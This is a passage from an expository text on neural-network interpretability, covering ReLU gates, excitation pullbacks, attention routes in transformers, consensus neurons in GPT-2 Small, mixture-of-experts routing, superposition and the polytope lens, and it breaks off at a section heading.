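A gate records whether a neuron's total is above zero, but not how far above. In the backward pass, a neuron with a total of 0.01 therefore passes the gradient through just as one with a total of 100 does, while a neuron at −0.01 blocks it. Satkiewicz (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on ReLU Networks*, argues that gradients of image classifiers look like noise because they include neurons that are on by accident and leave out others whose totals are just below zero.

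The proposed remedy leaves the forward pass alone, so the network's outputs stay the same. In the backward pass, it replaces each gate with a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the neuron's total z:

```
soft gate = sigmoid(z / 0.3) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/0.3))
```

The resulting modified gradient is called an *excitation pullback*. In the example network, consider two inputs on either side of the line where h3 switches:

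| Input | h3's total | Gradient for x1 | Excitation pullback for x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.99, 10) | 0.02 | −2 | −1.03 |
| (3.01, 10) | −0.02 | 0 | −0.97 |

The pullback hardly changes where the gradient jumps. But neither pullback predicts how a tiny change in x1 affects the output, while the gradient predicts this exactly on both sides of the jump. The method also recovers only paths that were nearly active. At (4, 5), where h3's total is −2, the soft gate is about 0.001, so the path stays blocked.

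Satkiewicz justifies the change with a *path stability hypothesis*. Each input's activation pattern keeps fluctuating during training, but according to the hypothesis it fluctuates around a core set of neuron paths that forms early and largely determines the output. These core paths should be the ones whose neurons have high totals at the end of training, so soft gates would pick them out. If the hypothesis is right, the network behaves roughly like a linear model on a fixed set of path features, and the pullback approximates that model's gradient.

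The proposed model is linear in the path features, as in the table for (−1, 4) and (−3, 1), but those features depend on the image in a highly nonlinear way, through the gates. This distinction bears on an objection from a reader of *It turns out that DNNs are remarkably interpretable*, the forum post that presents the method, who said that linear models cannot do what people want from neural networks.

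The 2025 tests are mainly visual. Satkiewicz took three classifiers trained on ImageNet (ResNet50, VGG11 with batch normalisation, and DenseNet121) and one random photograph from each of five classes, including a church, a garbage truck and a golf ball. For each photograph, he shows the pullback for each of the five labels and for "ostrich". He also changes the photograph in ten steps along the pullback to see what raises the label's score. These changes look far more like parts of the target object than changes along the ordinary gradient. Replacing 0.3 with other values between 0.15 and 0.5 made little difference, but results were weaker with a newer set of trained weights for ResNet50, and the method did not yet handle attention, a central component of transformers.

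Guided backpropagation also produced clear pictures, and those pictures turned out to depend little on the later layers. The soft gates keep the negative values that guided backpropagation discards, but the resemblance is still a good reason to ask for measurements.

A later version of the work, which uses the name "soft pullbacks", adds some. It also extends the method to attention and compares it with the ordinary gradient on 1,000 ImageNet validation images:

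| Measure | VGG, gradient | VGG, soft | Vision transformer, gradient | Vision transformer, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting how the output responds to altered inputs (lower is better) | 100.1 | 16.3 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| Correlation between pixel scores and the effect of removing pixels (higher is better) | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| Change in the map after a slight change to the image (lower is better) | 0.898 | 0.212 | 1.034 | 1.066 |
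| Similarity to the map for a random other label (lower is better) | 0.053 | 0.064 | 0.030 | 0.006 |

In the developers' own tests, the soft version is clearly better on the first three measures for VGG, and the last row shows that its VGG maps are specific to a label. The gains on the transformer are small or absent.

These results support the pullback as a description of how the output responds to moderate changes. They do not test the path stability hypothesis, because averaging over nearby regions could produce the same improvement whether or not a core set of paths forms early. Testing the hypothesis would require tracking the active paths of individual images through training. Satkiewicz presents the hypothesis as exploratory, expects it to hold only partly, and notes that it is trivially true if "early" can mean close to the end of training.

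### Do informative patterns have to be understandable?

Every network's activation patterns are fixed once training stops, whether or not the network is easy to interpret. Pérez-Corral and colleagues suggest that settled patterns help interpretability, because a network with fixed patterns is an explicit collection of affine maps. But the credit network that Sudjianto and colleagues unwrapped into 7,423 affine maps also had fixed patterns, and they did not make its maps easier to read.

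Even if a gate is stable and carries a lot of information, it may not correspond to anything a person could name. The random gates in the frozen-gate experiments never change, and they carry enough information for trained weights to recognise about 96% of handwritten digits. Yet each gate tests a random combination of its inputs, which nobody would expect to match a recognisable concept.

Learned gates do better than random ones, so their conditions must suit the task in some way. That is a reason to look for meaning in them, and the linear gates of Yadav and colleagues make this easier. Four layers of 128 such neurons have 268 million possible combinations of one neuron per layer, but all of them depend on only 512 linear tests, few enough for someone to inspect every one. Yadav and colleagues illustrate their approach on points in a plane, where each test is a line one can draw. For a CIFAR-10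 image, each test is a list of 3,072 coefficients, one for each colour value of each pixel, and someone still has to work out what it detects.

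## Does the account carry over to transformers?

Most of the networks discussed so far were fully connected or convolutional, and nearly all of their nonlinearity came from ReLUs. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, also contain attention and normalisation, and many use a smoother activation function than ReLU.

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one by a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a series of blocks. Each block computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them, so every token's vector is a running total, known as the *residual stream*. After the last block, the model turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token. A typical block has three kinds of part:

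- *Attention* moves information between tokens. Each attention head scores how relevant every earlier token is to the current one. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head returns a weighted average of values computed from the tokens' vectors.
- *Normalisation* divides a vector by a measure of its own size, which keeps the numbers in a steady range.
- The *feed-forward layer* is an ordinary layer of neurons followed by an output matrix. It processes each token's vector separately.

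### Which parts branch?

Attention has no branches because it has no threshold at which to switch from one linear formula to another. If a head attends to two tokens with scores of 2 and 0 and values of 2 and 0, the attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the head returns 1.76. Doubling the scores and values changes the weights to 0.98 and 0.02, and the head returns 3.93, which is more than twice as much. The output is nonlinear even though no gate has flipped, because the head multiplies the weights by the values and both depend on the input.

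Normalisation doesn't branch either. Dividing (3, 4) by its root mean square of 3.54 gives (0.85, 1.13), and dividing (6, 8) by its own root mean square gives the same result. No affine map can normalise every vector this way.

Only the feed-forward layer contains gates, and they are exact only if it uses ReLU. As a function of its input vector, a ReLU feed-forward layer is a network with one hidden layer, so everything in the earlier sections applies to it. Pérez-Corral and colleagues recorded the gates of their transformers in the feed-forward layers and excluded softmax attention from their piecewise-linear analysis.

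In the whole model, each ReLU gate still tests whether a total is positive, but attention has mixed the tokens before they reach the gate. The boundary where the gate switches is therefore generally curved in the space of the original inputs. A path condition is still a list of inequalities, but they are no longer linear, so linear programming can't determine whether any input satisfies them.

To get an affine map for the whole model, we also have to fix the attention weights and the normalisation scales at their values for one input. This is a much stronger restriction than fixing gates, because almost any change to the input alters the attention weights a little, whereas each map in a ReLU network holds throughout an activation region.

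### What GELU does to a gate

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, uses the activation function GELU. It multiplies a neuron's total by the probability that a standard normal random number is below that total. This probability acts as a soft gate:

| Neuron's total | ReLU | GELU | GELU's soft gate | GELU's slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | 0.001 | −0.012 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.159 | 0.159 | −0.083 |
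| −0.1 | 0 | −0.046 | 0.460 | 0.420 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.054 | 0.540 | 0.580 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 1.083 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.996 | 0.999 | 1.012 |

The neuron is almost exactly on or off when its input is far from zero. Between about −1 and 1 it is partly on, and recording it as 0 or 1 discards information that affects the output. These soft gates are part of the model's own calculation, whereas Satkiewicz's soft gates, in the previous section, changed only the backward pass of a ReLU network.

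The last two columns also differ from each other. For ReLU, the gate is both the multiplier on the total and the slope, the rate at which the output changes with the total. For GELU at a total of 1, the multiplier is 0.841 and the slope is 1.083, so holding the gate fixed at 0.841 gives the right output but underestimates how much the output changes when the total changes slightly.

SwiGLU, which Meta's Llama 3 models use, departs further from an if-statement. Each neuron computes two totals, passes the first through a function similar to GELU, and multiplies the result by the second. If the totals are 10 and 2, the neuron returns about 20. Doubling the input doubles both totals, so the neuron returns about 80. The formula is close to quadratic even when the gate is fully on, so making the gate perfectly sharp wouldn't make the layer piecewise-linear.

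### Routes through attention heads

With the attention weights fixed, each head is a linear map, and one can multiply out a stack of attention layers just as we multiplied out the neuron paths. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, do this for small transformers without feed-forward layers. They also leave out biases and normalisation. For two layers with two heads each, a1 and a2 followed by b1 and b2, the expansion is:

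```
(1 + b1 + b2)·(1 + a1 + a2)·x
  =  x                                  skips both layers
  +  a1·x + a2·x + b1·x + b2·x          through one head
  +  b1·a1·x + b1·a2·x + b2·a1·x + b2·a2·x     through two heads
```

The 1 in each bracket represents information passing a layer unchanged, which is possible because a block adds its result to the residual stream. A route can therefore go through any one of a layer's heads or skip them all, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 routes here. With 12 layers of 12 heads, there are 13^12 routes, or about 23 trillion. Only 144 of them pass through exactly one head, and 9,504 through exactly two.

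These routes resemble neuron paths because the output is a sum with one term per route. But the routes have no on/off gates, so all 23 trillion normally contribute something, however small. They are not execution paths, because each input has only one execution path.

The short routes can be easy to interpret. The route that skips every layer predicts the next token from the current one alone, so it can encode that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Elhage and colleagues measured how much the longer routes matter in a two-layer model. They saved the attention weights from a normal run, then ran the model again with those weights while blocking routes through more than one head. They found that the blocked routes contributed little, but suspect that these routes matter more in larger models.

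The expansion doesn't show how earlier heads affect where later heads attend. This matters for *induction heads*, which Elhage and colleagues also discovered. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and predicts that it will come next. If a text contains "Mr Dursley" and later "Mr" again, the head attends to "Dursley" and raises its score. It can do this because a head in the previous layer has added information to each token about the one before. The earlier head influences where the induction head attends, not what it copies. Once we fix the attention weights, we no longer see that influence, and the route through the induction head alone seems to explain the prediction. Elhage and colleagues therefore expand the attention scores separately. Lists of active neuron paths had the same limitation at (4, 5), where they left out the effect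 of h2.

Adding feed-forward layers breaks the expansion, because a nonlinear function of a sum is generally not the sum of the function's values on each term. For example, ReLU(3 − 4) is 0, but ReLU(3) + ReLU(−4) is 3. Fixing the gates restores the expansion but adds many more routes. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and 3,072 feed-forward neurons, so it would have (13 × 3,073)^12 routes, or about 10^55. Elhage and colleagues call their limited progress on feed-forward layers a major weakness, since these layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

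### One linear map for one prompt

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, fixes everything at once in full-sized language models. The method runs a model on a prompt, then treats the attention weights, the normalisation scales and one factor of each gated activation as constants. What remains is linear in the input. The models have no biases in the relevant layers, so there is no constant term either, and the final vector is:

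```
output = J0·x0 + J1·x1 + … + Jk·xk
```

Each x is the vector of one input token, and each J is a matrix that depends on the whole prompt. In the first version of the paper, this formula reproduced the output with a relative error of about one in a million, for models as large as Llama 3.3 70B. The revised version, Golden's *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, covers models up to Qwen 3 14B and uses more precise arithmetic, which reduced the error to below 10^−13.

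The precision confirms that the calculation is correct, but it is not a discovery about language models. The formula would be just as exact for a model with random weights, because it follows from how the parts are built. Some matrix will always turn a given nonzero input vector into a given output, so these particular matrices matter only if we can learn something from them.

Golden uses a singular value decomposition to split each matrix into channels, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength, and looks for the tokens closest to each direction. Given the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The strongest output directions correspond to "most" and "first", and the input directions to words such as "bridge" and "Marin". In Qwen 3 14B, recognisable words appear only from about layer 25.

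A few channels also dominate. Golden measures this by adding up the channels' squared strengths and dividing by the largest square, so a matrix with only one channel scores 1. Over 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token averaged 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B. This dominance makes the maps much easier to summarise than their size suggests. Each matrix for Llama 3.2 3B has 3,072 × 3,072 entries, so an eight-token prompt gives about 75 million numbers.

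Golden also took a matrix from the middle of a model as it processed "The Golden Gate" and applied it to other prompts. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with a description of the Golden Gate Bridge. This suggests that the matrix carries the concept, but Golden presents only three pilot examples and doesn't compare the results with those from matrices for unrelated phrases.

Golden's maps hold only at the exact input, so we can't use them for the what-if reasoning we did with y = 5 − 2·x1, which held throughout a region. The revised paper therefore calls them "pointwise" linear, where the first version's title used "locally". In the GELU table, for example, a fixed gate of 0.841 reproduces the output at a total of 1 but gives the wrong rate of change. The ordinary gradient predicts the effect of tiny changes, but multiplying it by the input does not reproduce the output.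 In a ReLU network without biases, the same matrix reproduces the output and predicts the effect of tiny changes.

Golden replies that nearby inputs matter less for language models because real prompts consist of whole tokens, never slight variations of them. But people want to know what would happen if a word were different, and replacing a word changes every matrix that depends on it.

### Consensus and exception neurons in GPT-2 Small

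Another approach accepts that GELU's gates are soft and asks whether on/off states still describe something useful. In Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, the answer is a qualified yes for the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small. (MLP, for multilayer perceptron, is another name for a feed-forward layer.)

Balogh ran 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text through the model and fitted the best single linear map to the layer. He measured how nonlinear the layer is for each token by the part of the output that this map misses. He then counted a neuron as on if its GELU output was above 0.1, and looked for neurons whose states differed most between the 25% of tokens where the layer was most linear and the 5% where it was most nonlinear.

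One neuron, N2123, was on for 0.4% of the linear tokens and 80.7% of the nonlinear ones. Seven others did the reverse, dropping from 75–99% to 16–26%. Balogh calls the seven *consensus neurons* and N2123 the *exception neuron*. A follow-up study, Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, measured how the layer changes the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. The last column of this table comes from the follow-up, and the others come from the first study:

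| Consensus neurons on | Share of tokens | N2123 on | Size of the layer's output | Rise in perplexity without the layer | Layer's effect on the correct token's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 194.1 | 43.3% | +0.187 |
| 1 | 3.8% | 83.6% | 155.5 | 32.6% | +0.094 |
| 2 | 3.8% | 56.5% | 126.1 | 31.6% | +0.045 |
| 3 | 5.2% | 24.4% | 102.4 | 26.7% | +0.030 |
| 4 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 88.6 | 19.1% | +0.014 |
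| 5 | 19.1% | 4.5% | 82.3 | 17.6% | −0.004 |
| 6 | 29.2% | 1.4% | 76.2 | 14.7% | −0.014 |
| 7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 70.0 | 10.1% | −0.020 |

(Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that the model is choosing between, so lower is better.)

The trend is very regular, and training produced it. In an untrained copy of the model, N2123 was on equally often at every level. Balogh also tried 1,000 random sets of seven frequently active neurons and one rarely active neuron, and none produced as large a difference in the eighth neuron's activity.

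The evidence that N2123 and the consensus neurons exclude each other is weaker. Balogh reports that when at least one neuron of a pair is on, the other is off 93–98% of the time. But N2123 is on for only 11.3% of tokens. If it were independent of the consensus neuron N2, which is on for 78.3%, the pair would score about 89% on this measure, and Balogh observed 95.7%. In 220 of the 1,000 random trials, the exclusivity was higher than the real average.

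Balogh also used combinations of eight neurons, which are partial patterns in the sense of the earlier sections. One pattern, with N2821 on and the other seven off, was 41 times as common among slightly nonlinear tokens as among linear ones. Its typical tokens were words such as "a", "and" and "is". With N2600 also on, the typical tokens were "he", "she" and "it".

### Do on/off states keep the information?

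To test whether the soft gates matter, Balogh used the same eight neurons to predict two things, once from their on/off states and once from their actual values:

| Prediction | From on/off states | From actual values |
|---|---|---|
| Is the token in the most nonlinear quarter? (accuracy) | 79.2% | 78.8% |
| How large is the layer's output? (share of variance explained) | 0.22 | 0.36 |

Balogh concludes that the layer makes a binary routing decision about a continuous signal. Rounding the neurons' activations to 0 or 1 loses nothing on the first task, but the activations carry little information there. Both versions are only about four percentage points more accurate than always answering "no", which is right for 75% of tokens. On the second task, where the activations carry more information, rounding discards over a third of what they explain.

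The consensus neurons aren't close to binary either. On average, their output was above 0.1 for 74.5% of tokens but above 1.0 for only 23.4%. For about half of tokens, it was between those values, where GELU's soft gate is only partly open, at roughly 0.57 to 0.87.

The study's other argument for switching is that smooth curves fit the layer's nonlinear part badly. Polynomials explained at most 6% of its variance on highly nonlinear tokens in the tenth of twelve layers. In the last layer, where Balogh found the consensus neurons, polynomials explained up to 26%. A poor polynomial fit is also weak evidence for binary decisions, because many smooth functions of 768 inputs are hard to fit with a polynomial in 50 summary variables.

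### The last layer as pseudocode

*Darkness Visible* turns these observations into a short program with 27 named neurons. In simplified form:

```
consensus = number of the 7 consensus neurons that are on

if N2123 is strongly on:                  # 11.3% of tokens
    5 core neurons:         favour common words (the, in, and, a)
    10 differentiators:     lower wrong candidates, repair split words
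    5 specialists:          respond to paragraph and clause boundaries
else:
    the layer tends not to help, but it runs anyway

always:
    about 3,040 other neurons adjust the prediction
```

N2123 is one of the five core neurons. Balogh also gives each consensus neuron a linguistic role. N2600, for instance, is on for currency signs, dates and names. These labels come from inspecting the tokens associated with each neuron, and according to the first study, nobody has independently validated such labels.

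The program describes regularities in the layer but can't replace it. Setting N2123 to zero changes perplexity by less than 0.1%, and forcing it on for tokens with full consensus has no measurable effect. The neuron works as an indicator and doesn't control the computation, which is spread over the other neurons. In the terms of the earlier sections, "N2123 is on" is a statistical rule about the layer's behaviour and not a necessary part of it.

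The other named neurons don't account for much of the layer's effect either. Setting all 20 neurons in the exception branch to zero raised perplexity by 2.1%, while removing the whole layer raised it by 16.9% in the first study. Most of the layer's effect therefore seems to depend on neurons outside the program's exception branch. The size of a neuron's contribution is again a poor guide to its importance. The five core neurons supply 54% of the size of the layer's output in that branch, but removing them raises perplexity by only 0.2%.

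Balogh used the layer to question the earlier idea that particular "knowledge neurons" store facts. On 20 factual prompts, an attribution method picked out many of the same 27 neurons nearly every time, whatever the fact. Switching off the top 20 neurons for each prompt made the correct answer more likely for 17 of the prompts, and raised its probability by 8 percentage points on average across all 20 prompts. Those neurons don't seem to store the facts, at least in this layer. But the earlier work was on a different model, BERT, and GPT-2 could store the facts in earlier feed-forward layers.

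### Does the layer stop helping?

According to the last column of the large table, the layer raises the correct token's probability when up to four consensus neurons are on and lowers it when five or more are. Balogh concludes that skipping the layer at full consensus would save computation and improve the predictions.

Measured by perplexity, however, the layer helps even with all seven neurons on, since removing it makes perplexity 10.1% worse. Both results can be true because the two measures weight tokens differently. Suppose the layer changes the correct token's probability from 0.90 to 0.85 for one token and from 0.001 to 0.01 for another. The average probability falls from 0.4505 to 0.43, but perplexity improves from about 33 to 11. Perplexity depends on the logarithm of each probability, so the tenfold increase for the second token outweighs the small decrease for the first.

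The layer may therefore make the model less confident where it was already right and less badly wrong elsewhere. The follow-up also found that, at full consensus, the layer moved the correct token into first place 7,674 times and out of it 3,530 times. The crossover between four and five holds for average probability, but the layer is still useful beyond it.

The two studies also differ on how often N2123 is on. The first reports an output above 1.0 for 6.2% of tokens and the second for 11.3%, though both used the same model and the same kind of text. For the other neurons, the second study counts large negative outputs as "on", so its consensus levels differ slightly from the first study's.

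### How general is the structure?

Balogh reports that the full structure appears only in the last layer and predicts that deeper models will also have it in their last layer. The search behind the first claim wasn't sensitive enough to support it. Balogh automatically searched all 12 layers for groups of neurons that switch on together, scoring each pair by how often both were on when at least one was. The highest score outside the last layer was 0.384. In the last layer, the search found nothing above 0.123, even though the known core neurons there reach 0.998. Since the search missed the known structure, it could have missed similar structures in other layers. The first study, which used looser criteria, had found some form of consensus pattern in six layers.

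The tests on larger models are no more conclusive. Balogh found no clean version of the pattern in GPT-2 Medium or GPT-2 Large, but the published tables for those models track neurons with the same numbers as in GPT-2 Small. Neuron numbers are arbitrary, so neuron 2123 in a larger model has no connection to neuron 2123 in GPT-2 Small. Finding the pattern would require a new search in each model, which Balogh leaves to future work. Balogh also suggests that a small model may have to switch sharply because it has too few neurons for anything smoother. So far, the detailed account covers only a single layer of GPT-2 Small, on one kind of text.

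### How much of the nonlinearity can a linear map replace?

If a feed-forward layer behaves almost linearly, its activation patterns hardly matter, however many of them there are. Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, measured this in six models by replacing one feed-forward layer at a time with the best-fitting linear map:

| Model | Layers tested | Rise in perplexity, cheapest layer | Rise in perplexity, most costly layer |
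|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23 | 1.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | 0.38% | 3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 5 | 8.6% | 117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 6 | 3.1% | 28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 6 | 7.4% | 31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 1.9% | 513.2% |

In GPT-2 Large, no single layer's nonlinearity contributed more than 3.7%. In the largest Pythia model, the first layer was essential, but the middle layers could be replaced with little loss.

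In GPT-2 Medium, replacing any one of layers 4 to 15 raised perplexity by at most 2.5%, but replacing all 12 at once raised it by 246%, far more than the sum of the individual increases. Removing one layer's nonlinearity does little harm partly because the other layers keep theirs. The single-layer results therefore don't show that the whole model could do without half its nonlinearity.

Balogh also trained a simple classifier to choose, for each token, between the original layer and the linear map. In GPT-2 models, it sent 25–56% of tokens to the linear map and worsened performance by less than 1%. This small loss is weak evidence of effective routing, because in a layer where full replacement worsens performance by 2%, sending a random 40% of tokens to the linear map would worsen it by only about 0.8%. The classifier was barely better than chance at identifying which tokens needed the original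 layer, with an AUC of 0.54 to 0.61. Better evidence of some skill comes from four layers of GPT-2 Medium, where the mixed version outperformed the original by up to 0.10%.

A more informative, negative result from the same study is that whether a token needed the nonlinear layer depended on the context rather than the word. The classifier had at first seemed to separate function words such as "the" from content words. Balogh listed 221 tokens that appeared to need the layer in one set of Wikipedia articles. Of the 149 that also occurred in other Wikipedia articles, only 47 still seemed to need it, and the correlation between the two sets was 0.04. The correlation with fiction was −0.06. This is a reason for caution about the word classes in the GPT-2 Small pseudocode, which Balogh hasn't tested on a second kind of text.

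Finally, Balogh replaced four middle layers of GPT-2 Medium with linear maps and trained the rest of the model further. Perplexity on Wikipedia text fell by 10.2%, which Balogh takes to mean that the nonlinear layers were harmful. However, extra training alone lowered an unmodified copy's perplexity by 14.8%. Only a version that learned how to mix the linear and nonlinear layers did better than this copy, with a fall of 17.3%. That version's perplexity on fiction was 19.7% higher than the original model's, so part of the gain came from specialising in Wikipedia.

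### Neuron paths in vision transformers

Transformers also classify images, by treating small patches of a picture as tokens. In *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) look for one influential feed-forward neuron in each layer, so a neuron path in a 12-layer model is a list of 12 neurons. Attention and the residual stream lie between these neurons, so each one need not feed directly into the next.

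They began by scoring neurons individually in two 12-layer models with almost the same design, which had learned from the same images by different training methods. The layers with the most influential neurons in one model were nearly the reverse of those in the other. Wang and colleagues argue that single-neuron scores miss how information passes through the layers, so they score sets of neurons together:

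1. Set the chosen neurons to 0 and raise them together to their actual values in small steps.
2. At each step, add up the gradients of the correct label's probability with respect to all the chosen neurons, then average these sums over the steps.
3. Multiply the average by the sum of the neurons' actual values.

The search goes through the model layer by layer, each time adding the neuron that gives the highest joint score.

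The third step makes the score hard to interpret. The averaged-gradient method in the earlier sections multiplies each neuron's value by its own gradient, so the results add up to the change in the output. The third step also multiplies each value by the other neurons' gradients. If the output is 2a + b, with a = 1 and b = 3, then switching both neurons on raises it by 5, but the joint score is (1 + 3) × (2 + 1) = 12. A neuron with a large value can therefore get a high score because of another neuron's gradient.

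Wang and colleagues report that their paths influence the output more than those found by existing methods, that images of the same category tend to share paths, and that similar categories have similar paths. They also used the neurons on these paths to guide pruning and found that the pruned models kept much of their ability. These results suggest that the earlier findings about class-specific paths in convolutional networks extend to transformers. They don't show that information has to pass through an important neuron in every layer, because the method always chooses one per layer.

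### Models that choose between experts

Some transformers contain hard branches. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, a feed-forward layer consists of several separate networks called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token, and only the few highest-scoring ones run. This is closer to an ordinary if-statement than a ReLU is, because the router's choice determines which calculations take place.

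The list of experts the router chooses for a token is a kind of execution path, and it is short. In a 12-layer model that chooses two of eight experts per layer, the path is 12 pairs of numbers, with 28 possible pairs at each layer. GPT-2 Small, by comparison, has 36,864 soft gates. If the router computes its scores with a single matrix, the condition for one expert to score higher than another is also a linear inequality in the vector that enters the layer.

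Balogh compares the consensus pattern in GPT-2 Small to this kind of routing, and describes the classifier that chooses between a feed-forward layer and its linear replacement as a router with two experts. The comparison is loose for N2123, because it can be removed without consequence, while a router's choice always decides which experts run. Balogh also finds that context matters more than the word, which suggests that labelling an expert by the words it receives could be misleading.

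The expert route still leaves most of the computation unexplained. Each expert is a feed-forward network with its own gates, usually soft ones, and attention works as before, so two tokens with the same route can be processed quite differently. Unlike in a ReLU network, the output can also jump. When two experts' scores cross, the model switches from one to the other, and their outputs may differ at that point.

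## Are paths or features the better unit of explanation?

An activation pattern records which neurons were on for an input, but not what each neuron detects. Much research on language models avoids having to work that out by looking for *features*. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, and most researchers think it corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's activations. For example, one direction might correspond to "this text is in French", and the further the activations extend along it, the more strongly the network represents the text as French.

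Anthropic (2023) gave the usual reason for not using neurons as the unit of explanation: although they are the natural units of the computation, many are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to seemingly unrelated things. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

### How a network could hold more features than it has dimensions

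The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents many more features than it has dimensions by letting the features overlap. For example, two numbers can represent three features, A, B and C, if their directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, a later neuron multiplies the two numbers by that feature's direction, adds the products and applies a ReLU:

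| Features present | The two numbers | Readings of A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that is active alone is recovered perfectly, because the ReLU removes its interference with the others. Two active at once are recovered at half strength, and three cancel out. So the scheme works only if features are rare enough that few occur together. The scheme also makes the first number polysemantic, since all three features change it.

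To separate such a mixture, researchers train a second network called a *sparse autoencoder*. It usually has many more hidden units than the layer it studies has dimensions, and it learns to rebuild the layer's activations from a few active units at a time. Each unit is a candidate feature with its own direction. A *transcoder* is similar, but it takes the input of a feed-forward layer and predicts the layer's output, so it can stand in for the layer. nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, writes the activation of a transcoder feature as:

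```
activation = max(0, x·e + c)
```

Here x is the input, e is the direction that the feature reads and c is a constant. This is the formula for a ReLU neuron, so a transcoder of this kind is a ReLU network with one hidden layer and its own gates and activation regions. Using one replaces the model's gates with gates that open rarely, in the hope that people can tell what opens them.

In a note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers allow for features with several dimensions rather than a single direction, and expect most of their methods to adapt easily. They consider it much more important that features behave linearly, and would have to start again if features did not. Behaving linearly means roughly that features combine by addition and that scaling one changes only its intensity.

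Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Polysemantic neurons can have other causes, and methods like sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features even without superposition. Their success is therefore weak evidence for the hypothesis.

### What scaling does to a direction

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, object that directions alone can't describe a network whose gates depend on how large the activations are. The example network shows the problem. For the input (4, 5), the first layer's activations are (1, 5), h3 is off and the answer is "no". Multiply both activations by a number s, which leaves their direction unchanged, and the output becomes:

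```
y = ReLU(s·1 − s·5 + 2) − 1 = ReLU(2 − 4s) − 1
```

When s falls below ½, h3 turns on. When s falls below ¼, the answer changes to "yes". The activations (0.2, 1) point in the same direction as (1, 5) but lead the rest of the network to the opposite answer. A real input, (2.4, 2.6), produces the activations (0.2, 1).

Larger networks do this too. When Black and colleagues scaled up the hidden activations for a photograph of a cougar, the classifier changed its answer to "cheetah". They note that the new label is often related to the old one, which suggests the direction keeps some of its meaning. But the feature view doesn't specify the range of scales over which a direction keeps the same meaning.

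Black and colleagues propose to describe that range using activation regions, which they call polytopes. The activations at any chosen layer are the input to the rest of the network. The gates of the later layers divide the space of these activations into regions, and within each region the rest of the network is one affine map. They call the list of gates for a region its *spline code*, which is the part of the execution path that runs through those later layers.

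Neighbouring regions differ in a single gate, so their affine maps should usually be similar in a large network, provided that no weight is unusually large. Black and colleagues therefore suggest that a feature is a group of nearby regions with similar maps. Execution paths could then be meaningful even though almost every input has its own, because inputs with similar codes undergo similar transformations.

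### Three predictions about regions

Black and colleagues made three predictions and tested them on InceptionV1 and GPT-2 Small. The first was that a direction with several meanings passes through several groups of regions that each have one meaning. They clustered activations from both models, then clustered spline codes, counting two codes as close if few gates differed. Most clusters of activations had one recognisable meaning, and clustering codes also grouped similar examples. In GPT-2 Small, one cluster of codes contained "http" and "https", and another contained synonyms for groups of patients in medical trials.

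The codes work even though they record only whether each neuron was above its threshold. Each gate sets a condition on the activations, so the full code confines them to a small region and preserves much of the information about their size.

The clusters are only modest evidence for the first prediction. Activations that lie close together usually come from similar inputs, whether or not boundaries between regions play a role. In an online discussion of the work, a reader suggested a sharper test, which involves recording how far each example lies along one polysemantic direction and checking whether those positions form clusters with one meaning each. Clustering whole lists of activations doesn't show whether they do.

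Black and colleagues also looked for directions, using non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of activations as sums of a few non-negative patterns. Most of the directions they found in the fourth layer of GPT-2 Small had a single meaning, and they found such directions in InceptionV1 too. Some directions therefore keep their meaning across the regions of a layer, which supports the feature view as well.

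The second prediction is that training places more boundaries between inputs of different kinds. Black and colleagues measured the density of boundaries between two images by counting the gates that differed and dividing by the distance between the images' activations. Without the division, images from different classes would score higher because their activations are further apart. The density was lower between images of the same class than between images of different classes. The difference was small but very unlikely to be due to chance (t = −14.7). It was absent in an untrained network and grew in the layers closer to the output, where one would expect the network to represent whole objects.

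The third prediction, that a direction would change meaning where scaling carried it across many boundaries, held only in part. As Black and colleagues scaled activations down, they found a dense shell of boundaries around the origin that peaked roughly halfway between the original activations and zero. The shell appeared in every direction they tried, including random ones, but not in untrained networks. Scaling up crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, yet the predicted class still changed many times. Their explanation is that large activations can move a long way under a single affine map. The boundaries therefore marked the lower end of a direction's valid range but not the upper end.

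### Does a region mean anything by itself?

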